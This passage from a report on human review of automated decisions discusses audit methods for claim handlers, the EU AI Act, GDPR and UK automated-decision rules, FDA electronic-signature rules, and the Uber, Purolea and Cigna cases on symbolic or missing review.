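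Outcome follow-up does not require invented errors. The insurer could pick 200 accepted claims at random from each office and have an experienced handler reassess them from the original documents, without seeing the earlier decision. About six of the 200 Leeds claims would turn out to be wrong, and there would be a 92 percent chance of finding no errors in the Bristol sample.

Waiting for complaints would not work as well, because a traveller who receives too much has no reason to complain and one who receives too little may not notice. The hotline had a similar gap, since the county learned little about families it did not investigate. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe a theoretical model by de Véricourt and Gurkan in which this gap prevents people from ever learning how good a machine is. For example, a doctor who overrules a recommendation to take a biopsy gets no biopsy result to show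 whether the machine was right. Random checks have to include cases where the decision would otherwise prevent anyone from learning whether it was right.

Decision times are easier to collect but harder to interpret. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same, and whether reviewers take longer over more complex work. If a Leeds handler spends 20 seconds on a claim with one receipt and the same on one with 30 pages of documents, the handler probably isn't reading the documents. The insurer could use the times to decide where to plant errors or re-examine claims first.

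The number of abstentions can help the insurer find problems that the override rate doesn't show. Suppose both offices receive the same mixture of claims, including some for antique watches that ordinary handlers are not qualified to value. If Bristol's handlers abstain 90 times in a year and Leeds's handlers abstain twice, the Leeds handlers are probably deciding claims that they should pass to someone else. A handler who abstains very often, however, may be leaving difficult work to colleagues. The insurer can test whether handlers abstain when they should by planting a claim for an antique watch.

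Abstentions can also lower the override rate. If Bristol's handlers began passing most doubtful proposals to a specialist, their override rate would fall even though no more errors got through. The insurer therefore has to follow each abstained claim to its final decision and count any correction the specialist makes.

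## What laws require of human review, and what courts and regulators found missing

Most laws on automated decisions focus on whether a person took part in the decision and could have changed it, and specify much less about what that person must record. But if someone disputes a decision, the outcome often depends on what the organisation can prove about its reviewers, so one that keeps only the legally required records may still lose.

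### The EU AI Act

The human review duties in the EU's AI Act of 2024 apply to *high-risk* systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess people's credit. Some fall on the *provider*, which develops the system, and others on the *deployer*, which uses it.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or override an output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties don't amount to a decision gate, because Article 14 describes someone who is, in Baum and Laux's terms, on the loop. A system that acts by default could therefore comply if its overseers were able to step in.

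The exception is remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces in a crowd with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can exempt police, border and asylum authorities from this requirement if it would be disproportionate.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically, so that people can spot risks and monitor the systems in use. It does not generally require logging what a reviewer decided. For remote biometric identification, the log must include the time of use, the database, the input that produced the match and the identity of the people who verified it, but it need not include why they confirmed the match.

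Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the automatic logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other laws provide otherwise. Six months is short for a disputed decision. The traveller with the lost suitcase complained after a year, and the outside investigator looked at the claim after two. The logging rules would not have applied to this claim, because the Act's list of high-risk uses covers insurance only where AI assesses risks or sets prices for life and health policies.

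None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation of July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, postponed them. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the European Commission had wanted the start to depend on whether technical standards were ready, but the Parliament and the Council insisted on fixed dates.

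The amending regulation does not change the wording of Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26. But for the second group, it lets the Commission limit some duties, including those on logging and oversight, where product law already gives equal protection.

Many systems will stay outside the rules for longer. A system already on the market on the relevant date has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, and Cuatrecasas explain that the supplier can keep selling new units of the same model. A company could therefore buy a recruitment tool in 2028 that lacks the required logging, if the supplier first sold that model before December 2027 and has not significantly changed it. Systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

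### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation relying on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

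Genuine human review takes a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR, which gives companies a reason to claim they have it. Under guidelines that EU data protection authorities adopted in 2018, human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. Article 22 does not require a decision record, but the GDPR requires organisations to demonstrate compliance, which is difficult without records of what reviewers did.

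A gate can also come too late to count. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scored how likely a person was to repay, and a bank refused that person a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the bank made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases.

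The Court was concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

Suppose an EU insurer buys fraud scores from another company, and its handlers refuse nearly every claim with a high score. By the same reasoning, the score could be the decision even though a handler signs each refusal. This is an argument by analogy, because the judgment concerned credit. The judgment also sets no percentage at which reliance becomes strong. This is a difficulty because handlers would also follow a very accurate score nearly every time, and rightly. To show that its handlers did more than pass on the score, the insurer would need records of the other evidence they considered and of claims they paid despite a high score.

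### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote its rules on automated decisions. Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new articles do not apply to earlier decisions.

Under the new rules, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The same phrase appears in the parallel rules for the police, in the part of the Data Protection Act headed *Automated individual decision-making* (2018). Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour.

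Failing the test now matters less because organisations may take most significant decisions by automation alone, though strict limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* quotes the regulator, the ICO, describing the change as one from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards".

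For the suitcase claim, the insurer could argue that handler 17's involvement was meaningful because the handler had the authority to change the amount, had the documents available and opened two of them. The traveller could answer that the handler took the only disputed fact from the AI system's own summary. If the traveller won that argument, and if underpaying a claim by 80 pounds is significant enough for the rules to apply, the insurer would have had to offer the safeguards, including a person to look at the claim again, but automating the decision would not in itself have broken the law. The result could be different if the handler had rejected the claim at a glance, as managers did with low-scoring job applicants in the ICO's recruitment study.

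The ICO published draft guidance on the new articles, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), on 31 March 2026. Hogan Lovells (2026) reported that the consultation would close on 29 May and that the final version was due in the summer. The guidance was still a draft in June. It is meant to inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, which would carry more weight than the guidance.

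The ICO's audit toolkit is more specific about records. In *Human review*, the ICO tells organisations to log when reviewers override AI decisions, and why. Under a different risk, it tells them to log "human review decisions", including challenges and overrides, and what the reviewer considered in reaching the final decision. The second instruction could be read to cover acceptances too, but someone reading quickly would probably set up only the override log.

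The toolkit also expects reviewers to have a manageable caseload, adequate training and enough independence to influence senior managers. It suggests "mystery shopping" with misleading information to test whether reviewers' input is meaningful. These are the regulator's expectations, not separate legal duties. The page still refers to the old Article 22, so organisations should check the page's legal references against the new articles.

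### Signatures in medicines manufacturing

Drug makers have worked with compulsory gates for decades. Under US manufacturing rules (part 211 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations), a company's *quality unit* must approve or reject ingredients, procedures and finished products, and must review the production records before the company releases a batch. A batch becomes final, in the sense used here, only after someone in that unit has approved it.

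Since 1997, a separate rule, 21 CFR Part 11, has set out what an electronic signature must contain if a company keeps those records on a computer. Each signed record must show the signer's printed name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, such as review, approval, responsibility or authorship. The signature must also stay linked to its record so that nobody can transfer it to another.

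If a chemist and a manager both sign a test report, stating the meaning of each signature lets a later reader tell that the chemist wrote it and the manager approved it. Part 11 does not require the manager to explain why. In CHAP's example of the drop in air pressure, the official recorded the cause of the drop, its effect on the product and the meaning of the signature. Of these, Part 11 on its own would require only the meaning of the signature. Another manufacturing rule requires a written investigation when a batch has an unexplained discrepancy, so the requirement to record a reason depends on something having visibly gone wrong.

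Part 11 requires a time-stamped trail of who created, altered or deleted a record, and new entries must not hide old ones. This trail preserves the original and the result of an override, but not the reason for the override. In 2003 guidance, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) said it would not normally enforce some parts of the rule, including the specific requirements for this trail, but it kept enforcing the signature requirements.

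The European Commission consulted from July to October 2025 on a draft AI annex (Annex 22) to the EU's manufacturing guide for medicines. The draft is not binding. It would exclude generative AI, and any model that can give different outputs for the same input, from applications that directly affect product quality, patient safety or data integrity. In less critical uses, qualified people would be responsible for checking that the outputs were suitable. A company that relied on human review to justify testing a model less thoroughly would have to keep records of that review and might have to check every output.

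The draft also suggests that a model with low confidence should return "undecided" instead of a doubtful prediction. This allows the AI to abstain, but the draft includes no equivalent option for the person who receives the result.

### Which outcomes the rules cover

The table sets these texts against the four outcomes.

| Text | Outcomes it addresses | Reason for accepting | Record of a reviewer abstaining | Status |
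|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26 | Override and reject; accept only for biometric matches | Not required | Not required | Applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| GDPR, Article 22 | None by name, but the reviewer must be able to change the result | Not required | Not required | In force since 2018 |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | None by name; involvement must be meaningful | Not required | Not required | In force since 5 February 2026 |
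| ICO audit toolkit | Override, with reasons; other review decisions less clearly | Arguably expected | Not mentioned | Regulator's expectations |
| 21 CFR Part 11, with part 211 | Accept and reject; changes to records | Only the meaning of the signature | Not required | In force |
| Draft Annex 22 | Human review in general | Not specified | Not mentioned | Draft |

None of the laws in force requires a reviewer to give a reason for an ordinary acceptance, and none of the six texts requires a record when a reviewer abstains. Solozobov maps the fields of DES to legal duties, but a format built to match these duties will lack acceptance reasons and abstention records unless its designers add them.

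The emphasis on overrides could do some harm. If an insurer followed only the first of the toolkit's two instructions, disagreeing with the AI system would take more work than agreeing with it. The emissions experiment suggests that this could discourage the independent judgement the log is meant to document, though nobody has tested this particular rule.

### The Uber drivers

The best-known judgments on symbolic review come from Amsterdam, where drivers sued Uber after it closed their accounts for alleged fraud. Uber's software had flagged the drivers, but Uber said that a specialist team then investigated each case under internal protocols, and that two employees had to agree before it closed an account. In 2021 the district court accepted this explanation and rejected the drivers' claim, finding "meaningful human intervention", according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules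 on automated decision making Uber*.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion on 4 April 2023 for three of the four drivers. Uber again described its software, team and protocols, but this court looked for evidence that the employees had influenced these decisions and found too little. It concluded that Uber had not shown the review to be "much more than a purely symbolic act", as quoted by Fountain Court, a set of London barristers.

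According to TaxiPoint, a trade news site, Uber had not made clear what qualifications the reviewers in Krakow had. It had also not explained how their work affected the outcome, and the court saw no sign that anyone had contacted the three drivers. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a case summary, adds that there were no examples or figures for drivers whom the team had spoken to after a first warning and before deciding whether to close their accounts permanently.

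The fourth driver lost on this point. Uber said it had interviewed this driver before closing the account, and nobody disputed it. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* explains that the interview made it sufficiently plausible that a person had really intervened. The interview was the difference, as nothing suggests that this driver's case went through different software.

Decision records might have changed the result for the other three. If Uber had been able to show which trips the two employees examined, what they found beyond the software's signal, and how often they dismissed such signals, the court could have assessed more than a description of the procedure. The records might equally have shown that the employees looked at nothing else, in which case Uber would still have lost, but the ruling would have rested on firmer evidence.

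Because the court treated the three decisions as solely automated, Uber also had to explain them by disclosing the main factors and their overall weight, in enough detail for the drivers to understand the reasons. Uber argued that this would reveal trade secrets, but the court held that protecting trade secrets did not justify withholding everything.

Six months later a judge found that Uber had not complied in the case of two drivers and owed them 584,000 euros in penalties, at 4,000 euros a day. According to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, an account by ADCU, the drivers' union that had supported the case, Uber had supplied only more information about its human review, which did not explain why the software had flagged the drivers.

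In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch law journal note, Metikoš (2023) criticises the court for limiting the right to an explanation to fully automated decisions. Under that limit, a company with a genuine reviewer owes the person less information about the algorithm, even if the algorithm largely determined the decision. Metikoš prefers the approach of the Austrian data protection authority, which in 2020 ordered an explanation for a decision that was not fully automated. On the Dutch reading, a traveller whose claim an attentive handler reviewed could have more trouble finding out why the AI system deducted 80 pounds than one whose claim no handler saw. The final AI Act, which Metikoš could not yet take into account, includes a right to an explanation of some decisions that rely on high-risk systems.

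A larger case followed in August 2026, when the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros. The French regulator, CNIL, had received the original complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers. Its *Automated decisions* (2026) reports a "complete absence of human intervention" in temporary suspensions for suspected fraud and in temporary or permanent suspensions for low customer ratings. The fine also covered a failure to tell drivers enough about profiling, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

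Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that Uber told Reuters its policies include human reviews and that it would appeal. The 2023 judgment concerned a review that Uber could not prove was meaningful, whereas in 2026 the authority found that these suspensions had no human review at all. A suspended driver can't earn, so even a temporary suspension pending investigation has the effect of a final decision from the first day.

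### Purolea's unreviewed documents

Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a small manufacturer in Michigan, used AI agents to write its drug specifications, procedures and master production records. After an inspection in October 2025, the FDA sent it a warning letter (*Purolea Cosmetics Lab*, 2026). The company had not reviewed the documents to make sure they were accurate and complied with the manufacturing rules. The FDA treated this as a violation of the rule that makes the quality unit responsible for approving or rejecting procedures and specifications.

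The inspectors also found that Purolea had never validated its manufacturing process, so it had no evidence that the process reliably produced what it should. The company replied that it had not known about this requirement because the AI agent never mentioned it. A reviewer who only checked the AI's documents line by line could also have missed the omission, since no line was wrong. A reviewer at a gate needs to know what the file should contain, like the handler who looks for a receipt because every luggage claim should have one.

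Purolea had stopped making drugs by the time of the letter. The FDA wrote that if the company resumed production and used AI for this work, an authorised person in the quality unit would have to review and clear any AI output or recommendation. This requirement covers advice as well as finished documents. The FDA did not specify what the record of each clearance should contain.

AI was only part of the case. The inspectors also saw insects and filth in the building, and the company had released products without testing them for microbes. The company would very likely have received a warning letter even if people had written every document. *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports an attorney's view that the letter does not mean the FDA opposes AI.

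### Cigna's bulk denials

Rucker, Miller and Armstrong's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), a joint report by the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, described a system that the American health insurer Cigna used for some tests and procedures. Software checked whether the treatment on each claim was on Cigna's list of acceptable treatments for the diagnosis. If it was not, the claim went to a company doctor for refusal. According to the report, doctors signed these refusals in batches without opening patients' files, and refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

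That comes to 100 hours of work. The average probably reflects doctors refusing whole batches with one click, since a former Cigna doctor said 50 refusals took about ten seconds. This would still be a gate under Baum and Laux's causal test if no refusal went out without the doctor's signature.

Cigna disputed the report, saying that the system was simple matching software and not AI, that it sped up payment to doctors, and that it ran after treatment, so no patient went without care because of it. Whether the software counts as AI matters little for review, because a doctor who sees only that two codes do not match cannot know why the patient's own doctor ordered the test.

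The internal records contained names, counts and times. An insurer might have kept them to show that a doctor had approved each refusal, but the reporters used them to show that doctors had not reviewed the cases individually. By their account, the records contained no sign that the doctors had looked at the patients' circumstances. An average time cannot prove that a particular refusal was wrong, but it can make it impossible to believe that doctors reviewed each case.

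Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In March 2025 a federal judge in *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna* dismissed some claims and allowed others to proceed, including claims that Cigna had not followed health plans under which a medical director decides what is medically necessary. The judge had to assume at that stage that the patients' allegations were true, so the ruling did not establish how the doctors had worked. A California law in force since January 2025 requires a licensed professional to make any decision to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity, and to consider the patient's records when doing so. The law does not require this review for approvals.

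### What the three cases have in common

Each of these disputes was about an acceptance. Uber's employees agreed with a fraud signal, Purolea used the documents its AI agent wrote, and Cigna's doctors signed refusals that the software had prepared. A log of overrides with reasons, the clearest instruction in the ICO's toolkit, would not have covered any of these decisions. It might have helped Uber indirectly by showing that its staff sometimes dismissed a signal. But to defend the decision against a particular driver, Uber needed to know what its employees had found when they agreed.

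Published cases overrepresent failures, so they cannot show that most gates are symbolic. People seldom sue over a correct decision, and regulators rarely write up a review that satisfied them. If a claimant dropped a complaint after an insurer produced a good record, the public would not hear of it. The case of the interviewed Uber driver is a rare public example of a court accepting evidence of human review, and it is public only because three other drivers won.

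### Paperwork and blame

Critics object that legal duties of review can protect the wrong party. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish compares the person nearest to an automated system with the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. This "moral crumple zone" protects the technology and its makers, because blame falls on a person who had little control over what happened. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where much of the blame fell on the operators even though a control panel light had led them to think that a stuck-open valve had closed.

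Green makes a similar criticism of government algorithms, and a named reviewer at a gate would clearly fit this role. In the suitcase record, handler 17 accepted 420 pounds without opening the receipt. An insurer that wanted a simple explanation could discipline the handler and keep using a model that cannot read photographed receipts. The report on Cigna also named one of the doctors and gave how many claims that doctor had refused, while the people who designed the process were harder to identify.

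The legal consequences in these cases, though, fell mainly on the companies. The courts and the Dutch authority ordered Uber, not its staff in Krakow, to pay. The FDA addressed its letter to Purolea's owner, and the patients sued Cigna. That answers part of the criticism, but an employer can still punish a reviewer internally, and that would not appear in a judgment.

A fuller record is better because a thin one, such as "Approved, user 17, 10:42", tells the investigator little except who handled the claim. With the full record, the investigator found the model's fault and other claims that it might have affected. The record would be fairer still if it included what the employer had decided: how many claims the handler had to finish that day, how much training they had, and which documents the screen showed first. The ICO's toolkit and Article 26 both make the organisation responsible for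 such conditions, but neither requires anyone to record them alongside the decision.

The laws in force require reviewers to write very little, and software can supply most of the rest of the record. The complaint about paperwork is still partly right, because a company can fill in every field without reviewing anything, and time spent on forms leaves staff less time for evidence. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026), which accompanies the draft guidance, estimates the cost to each organisation of becoming familiar with that guidance. It also reports that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently, which is a reason to have clearer rules.

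Reviewing a claim properly takes far more time than recording that it was reviewed. If Cigna's doctors had spent five minutes on each of the 300,000 claims, they would have needed 25,000 hours, or roughly 75 doctors working full-time for the two months. An insurer might reasonably decide that claims for cheap tests are not worth reviewing and pay them instead. It could also refuse them automatically where the law allows, and tell patients so. Patients would then know that no doctor had looked at their case and that they had to ask for a doctor's review.
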